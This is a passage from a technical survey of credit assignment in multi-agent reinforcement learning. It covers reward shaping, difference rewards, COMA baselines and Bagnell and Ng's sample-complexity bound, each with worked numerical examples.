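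Even the potential that favoured a mismatch never made the agents settle on one. Another group received bonuses of 10 for entering the coordination state and 30 for a mismatch that were not subtracted later. For these agents, a mismatch was worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match only 10 + 10 = 20, so they learned to mismatch. The potential-based reward led agents to a less rewarding equilibrium of the original game, while the plain bonuses created new equilibria.

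Devlin and Kudenko also extended Wiewiora's result on initial Q-values to several learners. An agent that starts with a fixed potential in its Q-table chooses actions with the same probabilities as one that receives the potential as shaping, so the other agents' experience doesn't change. Changing only one agent's initial Q-values can therefore lead the group to a different equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier work by Babes and colleagues in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

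It is hard to predict which potential will help. In a later version of the experiment, Devlin reduced the safe reward to 5 and the training to 500 runs. Agents without shaping learned to match less than 10% of the time. The potential that favoured a match helped considerably, but the one that favoured a mismatch helped even more. Devlin explains that the mismatch potential drew the agents into the coordination state more often, which gave them more chances to discover matching.

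The same potential had prevented matching in the earlier experiment. The discount factor also differed between the two versions, so the smaller safe reward may not be the only reason for the reversal. Potentials that changed at random throughout training also led to more matching than no shaping. More generally, Bahrpeyma points out that the invariance theorem for changing potentials does not determine the direction or size of their effect on learning.

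Recent work has moved agents between equilibria without adding a reward. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents on a repeated stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by hunting a stag together but can hunt hares alone. In nine of ten baseline runs, both agents ended up hunting hares, and the average reward per step across all ten runs was 1.30. When one agent learned to influence how the other learned, which the paper calls "shaping", both agents ended up hunting the stag in all five runs and earned about 3.96 each per step.

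In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), an outside principal steers the players with recommendations and payments. Its stag hunt experiment also aims for the outcome where both players hunt the stag. That outcome is already an equilibrium, so the principal only has to lead the players to it. Unlike a potential-based reward, which cancels out by the end of a run, these payments are a cost to the principal, and the experiments track their average size.

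## Giving each member of a team its own reward

Suppose 100 agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team reward is the number of agents that chose 1. Choosing 1 always adds 1 to the reward, but if the other 99 agents choose at random, their choices make the reward vary with a standard deviation of about 5. An independent learner then needs about 200 trials of each action to estimate the gain from choosing 1 with a standard error of 0.5. If its reward were its own choice, one trial of each action would be enough.

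In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) studied how to design individual rewards for a given team reward G. They looked for rewards that agents can learn from easily and that still lead to a high G when each agent pursues only its own reward.

### Alignment and learnability

An agent's reward gᵢ is aligned with G, or "factored" in Wolpert and Tumer's terms, if both always move in the same direction when that agent alone changes its action:

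sign[gᵢ(aᵢ', a₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] = sign[G(aᵢ', a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

They proved that the aligned rewards are exactly those of the form gᵢ = f(a₋ᵢ, G), where f increases with G. Any such reward is aligned because, with the others' actions fixed, f rises only when G does. Conversely, if gᵢ is aligned, two of agent i's actions that give the same G while the others' actions stay fixed must also give the same gᵢ. So gᵢ can depend only on a₋ᵢ and G, and it must increase with G.

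The team reward itself is aligned, but the agents in the opening example learn slowly from it. Wolpert and Tumer measure this problem with learnability, which compares an agent's influence on its reward with everyone else's:

learnability = average of |gᵢ(aᵢ', a₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)| over aᵢ' / average of |gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ') − gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)| over a₋ᵢ'.

If about half of the other 99 agents have chosen 1, redrawing one agent's choice at random changes the team reward by 0.5 on average, and redrawing everyone else's changes it by about 4, so the learnability is about 1/8. If an agent's reward is its own choice, the other agents' choices don't affect it, so the denominator is zero and the learnability is infinite. Wolpert and Tumer offer the measure as a guide for choosing between rewards and do not claim that it predicts how well a particular algorithm will do.

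A reward can't always be both aligned and perfectly learnable. Suppose agent 1 chooses a number x, agent 2 chooses a number y, and the team's reward is G = xy. A perfectly learnable reward for agent 1 depends only on x. But raising x increases G when y is positive and decreases it when y is negative, so no reward that depends only on x is aligned.

### The difference reward

If agent i's fixed default action is cᵢ, its difference reward is

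Dᵢ(a) = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

It is a simple case of what Wolpert and Tumer call the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would be like without him. The general version replaces any part of the team's history with fixed values and subtracts the team reward for the altered history from the team reward for the actual one.

In a one-shot game, the proof of alignment takes one line. The subtracted term does not contain aᵢ, so

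Dᵢ(aᵢ', a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ', a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

This holds for every default action. In the team game with rewards of 10 for (A, A), 6 for (B, B) and 0 for a mismatch, a default of B gives agent 1 these rewards:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 − 0 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

Switching from B to A raises agent 1's reward by 10 if agent 2 plays A and lowers it by 6 if agent 2 plays B, just as with the team reward, so all the equilibria remain, including the mixed one. Alignment alone would not guarantee this, because it preserves only the direction of each change, not its size. The earlier change from 10 to 100 for (A, A) was also aligned, but it moved the mixed equilibrium.

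The worse equilibrium, (B, B), also remains an equilibrium under these rewards. Alignment only ensures that, at an equilibrium, no agent can raise the team reward by changing its own action alone, and (B, B) meets that condition. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, write that such rewards make the Nash equilibrium and the team's optimum coincide, but this does not hold in general.

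Difference rewards do not always improve learnability. At (A, A), the team reward falls by 10 if either agent switches, so its learnability is 1. Agent 1's difference reward changes by 10 if agent 1 switches and by 16 if agent 2 does, so its learnability is only 0.625. The subtraction removes the part of the others' influence that does not depend on what agent 1 does, and at (A, A) there is no such part. In the game with 100 agents, a default of 0 removes everyone else's influence, so each agent's reward depends only on its own choice. Wolpert and Tumer expect large systems to resemble this case. For example, what someone does in Peoria, Illinois, hardly changes how one person's work in Los Angeles affects the American economy.

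The default action affects learnability but not alignment. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer derive an "aristocrat utility", which subtracts from the team reward its average over all of the agent's possible actions. Under some approximations, it is the most learnable reward of this kind. But the average depends on how often the agent takes each action, and those frequencies change as the agent learns from the reward. Wolpert and Tumer avoid this dependence by using a fixed, fictitious default action made up of a fraction of every action.

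Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on 60 agents choosing which nights of the week to visit a bar. A night is worth little to the team if the bar is nearly empty or overcrowded. The fractional default worked well however many nights each agent had to attend. A default of staying at home did slightly worse as the number of nights grew, and a default of attending every night did badly when agents had to attend only a few. The team reward did poorly throughout. All four rewards are aligned, so the differences in performance came from how well the agents learned from them.

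### When local rewards conflict with the team reward

A local reward measures only one agent's part of the task, so it is often easy to learn from, but it may not be aligned with the team reward. *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) studies 20 herders who each put up to six animals on a common pasture. Each animal gains $1,000 in value if there are at most 80 animals, and $15 less for every animal above 80. A herder's local reward is the total gain of its own animals, and the team reward is the total gain of all the animals.

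With four animals each, the team earns the maximum of $80,000. Suppose one herder adds a fifth animal:

| Reward | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reward | $4,000 | 5 × $985 = $4,925 | +$925 |
| Team reward | $80,000 | 81 × $985 = $79,785 | −$215 |
| Difference reward, default of no animals | $4,000 | $79,785 − $76,000 = $3,785 | −$215 |

The other 19 herders lose $1,140 in total, which outweighs the $925 gain. The local rewards always add up to the team reward, but this does not make them aligned with it. Wolpert and Tumer make the same point about rush-hour traffic. A change that shortens every driver's journey is good for traffic as a whole, but each driver can change only their own route, and doing so may slow everyone else down.

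If the team reward is the sum of the local rewards, a local reward is aligned when the agent's action either doesn't affect the others' rewards or never affects them enough to cancel or reverse the agent's own gain or loss. In the pasture, adding an animal always raises a herder's local reward, whatever the others do. So in the only equilibrium with local rewards, every herder grazes six animals and the team reward is $48,000.

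### Why step-by-step differences can fail

In a game with several steps, the one-line proof can fail because an agent's earlier moves can affect the subtracted term. The same problem arises with bonuses for another agent's action.

Suppose agent 1's first move takes the team to a good state or a bad state, with no immediate reward. On the next step the team receives 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, whatever agent 1 does there. With γ = 0.9, the two moves compare as follows:

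| Agent 1's first move | Value with the team reward | Difference reward on the first step | Difference reward on the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the good state | 9 | 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| To the bad state | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In the good state, the team would have received 10 even if agent 1 had taken its default action, so agent 1 gets no credit for bringing the team there. It becomes indifferent between the two moves, and leading the team to the bad state becomes an equilibrium. The result is worse if moving to the bad state also gives the team 1 immediately and the default is to move to the good state. Agent 1 then earns 1 for the bad move and 0 for the good one, so it strictly prefers the bad move, which is worth 1 to the team instead of 9.

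Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, infer from the 1999 theorem that difference rewards must change the equilibria of some game, but they do not construct one. The two-step game is such a game. They also write that any action increasing the difference reward increases the team reward, which is true of a single step but not of the whole run.

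### Comparing whole histories

The original wonderful life utility avoids this problem by comparing whole histories. The designer identifies the agent's effect set, which is everything in the history that its action could have influenced, and replaces all of it with fixed values. The utility is the team reward for the actual history minus the team reward for the altered one. Because the altered history does not depend on the action, the one-line proof applies again.

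In the two-step game, the effect set of agent 1's first move includes the state that follows. If we set that state to the bad one, the altered history has a team reward of 0 whichever move agent 1 makes. Agent 1 then receives 9 for the good move and 0 for the bad one. The calculation requires the actual history, the team reward function and the effect set, but not the transition probabilities, and the altered history doesn't have to be possible.

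Full observation can make the effect set larger, because if partners see agent 1's action and respond to it, their later actions belong in the set too. If the subtracted term left out agent 1's actions but kept its partners' responses, it would still depend on what agent 1 did.

Tumer and Agogino avoid this complication in a grid where agents collect tokens, because each agent chooses its moves from its own location alone. Removing one agent from the record of a run therefore leaves the other paths as they were. If V is the total value of the tokens collected so far, agent i's reward at step t is

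[V_t(everyone) − V_{t−1}(everyone)] − [V_t(without i) − V_{t−1}(without i)].

The rewards sum to the difference for the whole run. Unlike a step-by-step difference reward, this formula removes the agent's past actions as well as its current one.

In the smallest example, agent 2 can take a token worth 10 on its first move or go the other way for one worth 5. Agent 1 will reach the token worth 10 on its second move. If agent 2 takes that token, it receives 10 immediately and −10 on the next step, when agent 1 would have collected it. The total is 0, so agent 2 does better to go for the other token, and the team collects 15. With local rewards, agent 2 prefers 10 to 5, and the team collects 10.

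Tumer and Agogino then trained 40 agents on a 20-by-20 grid with the best tokens in one corner. With local rewards, the agents crowded into that corner and collected less than agents moving at random. With the team reward, they did slightly better but learned slowly. With difference rewards that used a fractional default, they performed almost optimally. When Tumer and Agogino increased the number of agents from 10 to 100 and enlarged the grid to match, performance quickly got worse with the team reward but hardly changed with difference rewards.

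### Comparing long-run values

Another way to account for later steps is to subtract Q-values instead of immediate rewards. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) give agent i the signal

Q^π(s, a) − Σ_a' πᵢ(a' | s) Q^π(s, (a', a₋ᵢ)),

where Q^π is the team's expected return and a' runs over agent i's own actions. If agent 1 picks either first move with probability one half, the two Q-values are 9 and 0 and their average is 4.5. The signal is then 4.5 for the good move and −4.5 for the bad one. The subtracted average is a baseline, so it leaves the average policy update unchanged. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites the original COMA result that learning still converges to a locally optimal policy.

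COMA has to learn Q-values for joint actions, which is difficult. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by taking differences of the reward function itself, or of a learned estimate of it. A method that only adds up such differences over the run would again give no reason to prefer one action over another in the two-step game, because every difference is zero.

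*MAGIC* (2026) instead uses a learned model to simulate what happens after an agent's actual action and after a replacement action, then measures how much the futures of the agent's teammates differ. A large difference can be good or bad for the team, so its size alone is not an aligned reward, and the method combines it with an estimate of the advantage.

Each comparison also requires extra reward evaluations. For a one-step task with K agents, *Look Back* (2026) counts 1 + K evaluations per run for difference rewards and 1 + 20K for COMA. With 60 agents, that is 61 and 1,201.

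### Avoiding a second simulation

Sometimes the agents act once and the system then evolves on its own before the team receives its reward. The designer could calculate each agent's difference reward by resetting that agent's action and running the system again, but this requires an extra run for every agent. *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* (Wolpert and Lawson, 2001) shows how to avoid these extra runs when the dynamics are linear.

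Suppose two agents choose x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, and the system turns these numbers into the final state (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) = (5, −1). Agent 1 contributed 2 × (1, 1) to this state. Subtracting this contribution leaves (3, −3), which is exactly what the system would have produced from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3. If the team reward is the product of the two final numbers, agent 1's difference reward is −5 − (−9) = 4. With quadratic dynamics, the designer subtracts every term that contains the agent's action. For other smooth dynamics, Wolpert and Lawson approximate the altered state from the slope of the dynamics at the actual starting point.

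The tests of these rewards used 50 agents and included cases where an agent could observe only part of the final state. An aligned version used the complete state for the team reward and the observed part for the subtracted term, so the unobserved part remained as noise. A second version used only the observed part for both terms, which made it less noisy but no longer fully aligned. When agents observed 75% of the state, the second version was about 90% aligned and consistently led to a higher team reward than the aligned version.

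Too much misalignment removed this advantage. In a harder task where most changes lowered the team reward, the misaligned version still worked well with 75% of the state observed, but with 25% observed it did worse than every other reward, including the plain team reward.

### Adding potentials

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. Counterfactual as potential (CaP) keeps the team reward and uses the reward the team would get without agent i as agent i's potential. Because CaP is potential-based shaping, it preserves the equilibria of the team game. DRiP shapes the difference reward with a potential chosen by the designer. It preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may differ from those of the team game. In the two-step game, DRiP would leave agent 1 indifferent in the long run.

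In practice, DRiP gave the best results. In a one-step task where 100 agents spread themselves over five sections of a beach, it converged 23.8 times as fast as difference rewards alone. Its potential in this task assigned each agent to a section, so the designer had to know a good arrangement in advance. With a potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections, DRiP performed worse at the end of learning than difference rewards alone.

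In another task, four agents on a grid had to observe four points of interest. The designer's potential contained less knowledge in this task, as it only rewarded moving away from the centre, where the agents started. On a 100-by-100 grid with unreliable moves, DRiP improved the team's result by 196% compared with difference rewards alone.

Local rewards also beat plain difference rewards on the large grid and matched them on a 10-by-10 grid. Local rewards are not aligned with the team's reward, because two agents watching the same point both earn a reward although the team counts only the better view. Devlin and colleagues explain these results by saying that the agents rarely got in each other's way and could easily learn which actions raised their local reward. A difference reward also gives an agent nothing for approaching a point until its view is better than every teammate's.

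### Results in shared pastures

Mannion and colleagues compared the rewards in one-step and 12-step versions of the common pasture, and in a task with 100 herds and nine connected pastures. A pasture with x herds is worth x·exp(−x/4), which is highest at four herds. The table gives team rewards near the end of training, averaged over 50 training runs.

| Reward used for training | Common pasture, 1 step | Common pasture, 12 steps | Nine pastures |
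|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | $80,000 | $80,000 | 11.77 |
| Team reward | $79,367 | $78,657 | 7.23 |
| Difference reward | $78,821 | $79,207 | 9.68 |
| Team reward with CaP | $78,295 | $77,614 | 7.71 |
| Local reward | $51,617 | $49,282 | 6.26 |
| Local reward with CaP | $77,691 | $63,622 | 6.44 |
| Random actions, no learning | $59,925 | $59,762 | 6.95 |

Local rewards led to worse results than random actions in all three tasks. With 20 herders, the team reward worked about as well as the difference reward, but learning was slower. With 100 herds, the difference reward did much better than the team reward. This fits the argument about noise, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

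In the 12-step version, the default action was to keep the same number of animals as on the previous step. The subtracted term therefore depended on the herder's own earlier choice, and the one-shot proof of alignment does not cover this case. The herders still came within about 1% of the best result.

The best arrangement of the nine pastures puts four herds on each of eight pastures and the other 68 on the ninth. Local rewards discourage herds from moving to a more crowded pasture, even when the move helps the team. If the herds are spread evenly, eight pastures have 11 herds and one has 12. A herd that moves from a pasture with 11 to the one with 12 lowers its local reward from 0.703 to 0.504 but raises the team reward by 0.024. Its difference reward, which is the team reward minus what the team reward would be without that herd, also rises by 0.024.

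Even so, difference rewards reached only 82% of the best possible result. One likely reason is that the gains become tiny once several pastures are overcrowded. With four herds on each of seven pastures and 36 on each of the other two, the team reward is about 10.31. Moving one herd between the crowded pastures raises the reward by about 0.0002, so the agents have almost nothing to learn from.

A designer who knew the best arrangement could do better with potentials. Adding a potential over actions that assigned each herd to its place to the team reward raised the result to 11.73. A potential that favoured the middle pasture for every herd gave 10.50 when it depended on the state. The same preference over actions gave 0.47, because it sent nearly all the herds there at once.

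In the common pasture, even agents with local rewards reached $79,559 in the one-step version when a potential over actions favoured putting out four animals. That outcome is not an equilibrium of the game with local rewards, since any herder could earn more by adding an animal. Correct potential-based shaping cannot create a new equilibrium, so either the agents had not reached an equilibrium when training stopped, or the shaping did not cancel exactly.

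All these tasks have a simple formula for what the team reward would be without one agent. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that has no such formula. Several agents each examine a region of a medical image, and another agent combines their findings into a report. The researchers calculated difference rewards by removing one regional agent's findings and generating the report again. Agents trained on these rewards produced reports that scored slightly worse on clinical measures than those from agents trained on the shared reward. The combining agent was not used to missing findings and could partly make up for them, so the difference in scores with and without a regional agent's findings did not isolate that agent's contribution.

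## What difference and local rewards add when actions are observed

In a single stage, the score that a difference reward subtracts depends only on the state and the other agents' actions, and in a fully observable game each agent sees both. One kind of learner that uses this information can therefore learn just as much from the plain team reward, once it has seen enough. This argument does not account for noise or for where the subtracted score comes from.

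### Why the subtraction can change nothing

Suppose agent i is a joint-action learner, which keeps a value for every combination of actions. Write b(s, a₋ᵢ) for the subtracted score. Once the agent has learned its table, each entry under the difference reward equals the entry under the team reward minus b(s, a₋ᵢ). To compare its own actions, the agent averages over the others' actions with weights w(a₋ᵢ), which it gets from how often it has seen those actions:

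Σ w(a₋ᵢ) [G(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − b(s, a₋ᵢ)] = Σ w(a₋ᵢ) G(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ w(a₋ᵢ) b(s, a₋ᵢ).

The last sum does not contain aᵢ, so it lowers the value of all the agent's actions equally. In the team game with rewards of 10 for (A, A), 6 for (B, B) and 0 for a mismatch, suppose the partner plays A with probability p:

| Reward | Value of A | Value of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10p | 6(1 − p) | 16p − 6 |
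| Difference reward, default B | 16p − 6 | 0 | 16p − 6 |

Both rewards therefore lead to the same choice for every p. An agent that knows the function G can also calculate its difference reward from the actions it sees, just as a single learner that knows the potential can add or remove the shaping.

Over several steps, the argument fails for rewards because an agent's earlier moves can affect the subtracted scores. It still holds if we subtract a function of the state and the others' current actions from the long-run Q-values.

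### Learners that do not average

The argument also assumes that the agent judges its actions by their average value. Claus and Boutilier tested joint-action learners that explore more optimistically. In their game, two agents have three actions each. The agents receive 10 if both play their first action or both play their third, and 2 if both play their second. If one plays its first action and the other its third, they receive a penalty, which was −10 in this test. Every other combination gives 0.

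With ordinary exploration, the agents sometimes settled on the reward of 2. One optimistic rule scored each action by its best possible outcome, but the agents did poorly with it because they couldn't coordinate on one of the two best pairs of actions. Another rule multiplied this best outcome by the estimated probability that the partner would choose the matching action. A third averaged the best outcome with the usual expected value. Agents using either of the last two rules reached a reward of 10 every time. An independent learner cannot use any of the three rules, because its table does not separate outcomes by the partner's action.

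A difference reward can change what an optimistic learner does. Suppose agent 1's default is its first action. The table lists agent 1's rewards against the partner's first, second and third actions.

| Agent 1's action | Team reward | Best case | Difference reward | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 0, −10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 2, 0 | 2 | −10, 2, 10 | 10 |
| Third | −10, 0, 10 | 10 | −20, 0, 20 | 20 |

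The first and third actions tie under the team reward, but an agent that looks only at the best case prefers the third under the difference reward. If agent 2 has the same default, it also prefers its third action, and the team receives 10. If agent 2's default is its third action, it prefers its first, and the team receives −10. Both difference rewards are aligned with the team reward, so the choice of default matters here only because the learners look at the best case instead of averaging.

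### Noise for an independent learner

A partner's choices look like noise to an independent learner. Suppose the partner plays A and B equally often. The table compares the two rewards with a third, which subtracts the average team reward over agent 1's own two actions.

| Reward | After A | After B | Gap between averages | Sum of the two variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 or 0 | 0 or 6 | 2 | 25 + 9 = 34 |
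| Difference reward, default B | 10 or −6 | 0 | 2 | 64 + 0 = 64 |
| Team reward minus the average over own actions | 5 or −3 | −5 or 3 | 2 | 16 + 16 = 32 |

If the agent tries each action m times, its estimate of the gap has a variance equal to the value in the last column divided by m. To reach a standard error of 0.5, it needs 136 trials of each action with the team reward and 256 with the difference reward, so learning is slower with the difference reward here.

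Nothing we could subtract would help much in this game. If the subtracted amount differs by d between the partner's two actions, the sum of variances is [(10 − d)² + (6 + d)²]/4. Its minimum is 32, at d = 2, compared with 34 at d = 0. The remaining noise arises because A is better by 10 against one partner action and worse by 6 against the other.

A joint-action learner hardly does better. Once it has seen all four combinations, it knows their rewards exactly, but it still has to estimate p. After N trials, its estimate of the gap 16p − 6 has a variance of 64/N, compared with 68/N for an independent learner that divides its trials equally between its actions. In the game that Claus and Boutilier used for their main comparison, where both matches give 10, both variances are 100/N. This calculation assumes a partner that keeps playing at random, while theirs was learning too, but it fits the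 small difference they found. They attribute that difference to the joint-action learners' estimates being further apart, which made the exploration rule favour the better action slightly more.

The difference reward is much more useful when the team reward is a sum of separate contributions, g₁(a₁) + … + gₙ(aₙ). Agent i's difference reward is then gᵢ(aᵢ) − gᵢ(cᵢ), which does not depend on the other agents' actions. In the earlier game with 100 agents, one trial of each action is enough. A joint-action table would not help, because it would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries and the agents would almost never repeat a combination. An agent that knows the reward is a sum could use the observed actions to estimate each agent's contribution, but it would have to separate 100 contributions.

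### A score for a joint action nobody tried

Suppose the agents in the team game play (A, B) on their first trial and receive 0. From this reward, each agent learns only the value of (A, B). If agent 1 also receives its difference reward with default B, it gets 0 − 6 = −6 and can infer that (B, B) is worth 6, although nobody has played it. If agent 2 receives its difference reward with default A, it gets 0 − 10 = −10 and can infer that (A, A) is worth 10, so between them the agents learn the values of both equilibria from one mismatched trial.

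With n agents, one trial can therefore yield up to n + 1 values of the team reward function. An agent that sees every state and action learns something new from these values unless it already knows the function. The extra values must come from a formula the designer knows, a simulator, or a learned model. A fair comparison of learning speed should count this knowledge or these extra evaluations along with the agents' own trials.

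### How little a team score contains

In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Bagnell and Ng proved that the missing information can be substantial even when the state and actions are fully observed. Their example has one state and ends after one step. Each of n agents has two actions, one of which gives it a local reward of 1 and the other 0. The learner sees only the average of the n local rewards. The best possible average is 1, but the learner doesn't know which action earns each agent its reward of 1.

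To guarantee an average of at least 0.95 in every such problem, the learner needs at least

m ≥ (0.32n − log 4) / log(n + 1)

trials. The proof counts how many different results the learner could have seen. Suppose first that the learner makes no random choices.

- In each trial the average can take only n + 1 values, from 0/n to n/n. After m trials there are at most (n + 1)ᵐ possible sequences of rewards, so the learner can end with at most that many different policies.
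- We pick each agent's right action by tossing a fair coin. Any fixed policy then has an average reward equal to the share of heads in n tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, the probability that this share reaches 0.9 is at most exp(−2 × 0.4² × n) = exp(−0.32n).
- The probability that any of the learner's possible final policies reaches 0.9 is therefore at most (n + 1)ᵐ exp(−0.32n). If m is below the bound, this is less than 1/4.
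- The learner's expected result is then below 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 = 0.925. So there must be at least one assignment of right actions for which it falls short of 0.95.

A randomized learner is a mixture of deterministic learners, so its expected result is also below 0.925 and the same conclusion holds.

The lower bound is about 21 trials for 400 agents and about 2,780 for 100,000 agents. Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights and suggest that learning might take on the order of 100,000 days. The theorem guarantees only that it takes at least about 2,780, because the bound divides by the logarithm. A simple method comes closer to their figure. Every agent plays its first action, and then one agent at a time switches to see whether the average rises or falls. For 400 agents, this takes at most 401 trials.

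With local rewards, one trial is enough for every agent to learn its right action. A reward of 1 means the action it played is right, and a reward of 0 means the other action is right. Local rewards for 400 agents can carry 400 bits of information, while a team score with 401 possible values can carry fewer than nine. Difference rewards can also identify every right action in one trial if every agent plays its non-default action, because the sign of each agent's difference reward then shows which action is right.

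The lower bound applies even to a central controller that chooses all the actions itself, so observing the other agents' actions can't remove it. The learner still can't tell which part of the score came from which agent.

### When the local rewards are noisy

Bagnell and Ng then tested a noisy version with up to 400 agents. An agent's local reward was 1 with probability 0.8 if it took the right action and 0.2 if it took the wrong one. One learner received each local reward. A second received only the total and used least squares to estimate what each agent's actions contributed. The learner with local rewards needed far fewer trials than the second, and a policy-gradient learner that received only the total did worse than both.

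We can calculate how large the difference should be if the agents choose at random and the learner sees all their choices. Each local reward has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the total for 400 agents has a variance of 64 even when we know every action. After m trials, the estimated gap between an agent's two actions has a standard error of about 0.8/√m from its local reward and 16/√m from the total. The true gap is 0.6, so reducing the standard error to half the gap takes about 7 trials with local rewards and at least 2,800 with the total.

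Observing the actions removes the noise from what the other agents chose, but not the noise from what happened to them afterwards. A difference reward removes the remaining noise only if the score for the default action uses the same chance events as the actual score. If a simulator draws new random events for the default action's score, the noise from the other agents doubles instead of cancelling.

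Bagnell and Ng also proved that with local rewards, the number of trials needed can grow only with the logarithm of n. In the noisy problem, suppose all agents play their first action k times and their second action k times. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given agent ranks its two actions wrongly with probability at most exp(−0.36k), so the probability that at least one agent does is at most n exp(−0.36k). Keeping this below 5% takes k = 25, or 50 trials, for 400 agents and k = 41, or 82 trials, for 100,000 agents. All the agents learn about their own actions in the same trials, so adding agents only slightly raises the chance that one of them ranks its actions wrongly.

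The general theorem covers tasks with many states and steps, but it makes several assumptions:

- Each agent's next state depends only on its own action and the states of its neighbours.
- The learner knows who the neighbours are, and no agent has more than a fixed number B of them.
- The team already has an exploration policy that tries every action in every combination of neighbouring states with at least some minimum probability.

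The learner follows the exploration policy, estimates all the transition probabilities and local rewards, and then searches for the best policy in the estimated model. The number of trials required is log n times a polynomial in the other quantities, including the length of a run and how many agents one agent can influence during it. The search needs no further trials, but it may need an enormous amount of computation. Bagnell and Ng outline how random actions could replace the assumed exploration policy, though the number of trials would then grow faster with B and the length of the run.

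This learner uses the local rewards as data about the team score. It still looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all agents, so it avoids the conflict that arose in the shared pasture, where each herder maximized its own local reward. In another experiment by Bagnell and Ng, agents did maximize local rewards while rebooting computers in a ring, where a failed computer made its neighbours more likely to fail. Policy-gradient agents with local rewards needed about the same number of trials for every network size, up to more than 100 computers, while agents with the team reward needed a number roughly proportional to the network size. Bagnell and Ng point out that the faster method is not guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

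### Baselines that depend on the others' actions

Policy-gradient methods can use observed actions in a different way. For a single agent, subtracting Φ(s) from the return leaves the average update unchanged. With several agents, we can subtract any function b(s, a₋ᵢ) from agent i's signal. In a given state, its average contribution to the update is

Σ_a₋ᵢ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) b(s, a₋ᵢ) Σ_aᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = Σ_a₋ᵢ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) b(s, a₋ᵢ) ∇1 = 0.

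The first step requires the agents to choose their actions independently given the state. If agent 2 could see agent 1's current action before choosing its own, b(s, a₂) would depend on agent 1's choice and the sum would no longer factor this way.

COMA, which subtracts the average Q-value over an agent's own actions, uses this result. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* to get the benefit of difference rewards without a simulator or a default action. Its signal has the same form as Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility, which changes with the agent's policy. This dependence is a problem in a reward but not in a baseline, because a baseline contributes zero to the policy gradient on average, whatever the policy is.

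COMA needs a Q-value for each action the agent could have taken. A network with one output for every joint action would become too large as the team grew. Foerster and colleagues instead give the network the other agents' actions as input, so it needs only one output for each of the agent's own actions and calculates them all in a single pass. In their tests on *StarCraft* battles, COMA did better on average than other methods that learn a policy and a value estimate together. The agents in these tests saw only part of the map, but the network that estimated Q-values received more information during training.

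The identity fails if the agent's current action can affect the baseline. Castellini and colleagues add up differences in immediate rewards over a whole run and say that this is equivalent to subtracting an unbiased baseline. Their proof averages over the agent's current action while holding the baseline fixed, but that action can change the later rewards included in the baseline. In the earlier two-step game, where the differences are always zero, their method gives an average update of 0. If agent 1 chooses each first move with probability one half, the correct average update to a single parameter is 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25. Their result holds for one-step tasks and for tasks where an agent's action does not affect the amounts subtracted later.

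*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) meets the condition in a team of two language models, where the Thinker writes reasoning to help the Solver answer a question. The paper compares the team's score with the Solver's score when working alone. It samples the Solver's solo score independently of the Thinker's current reasoning, so that score works as a baseline for the Thinker. Unlike COMA's baseline, this one requires an additional answer from the Solver, which provides a new measurement.

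COMA's learned baseline adds no new measurements. Its network estimates the value of an untried combination of actions from combinations the agents have tried, and the estimate can be wrong. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that the baseline measures an agent's contribution accurately only if the agent has tried the alternative actions often enough in the same state. Errors in the baseline still average out of the update, unlike errors in the estimated value of the action the agent took.

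### How much variance a baseline removes

We can compare several signals for a policy-gradient agent in the team game. Both agents play A and B equally often, and agent 1 has a single parameter, so the gradient of its action's log-probability is 0.5 after A and −0.5 after B.

| Signal for agent 1 | Average update | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.5 | 8.25 |
| Difference reward, default B | 0.5 | 8.25 |
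| Team reward minus its overall average of 4 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| Team reward minus its average over agent 1's actions (COMA) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Exact average value of the agent's own action (5 or 3) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Exact average value of the agent's own action, minus 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

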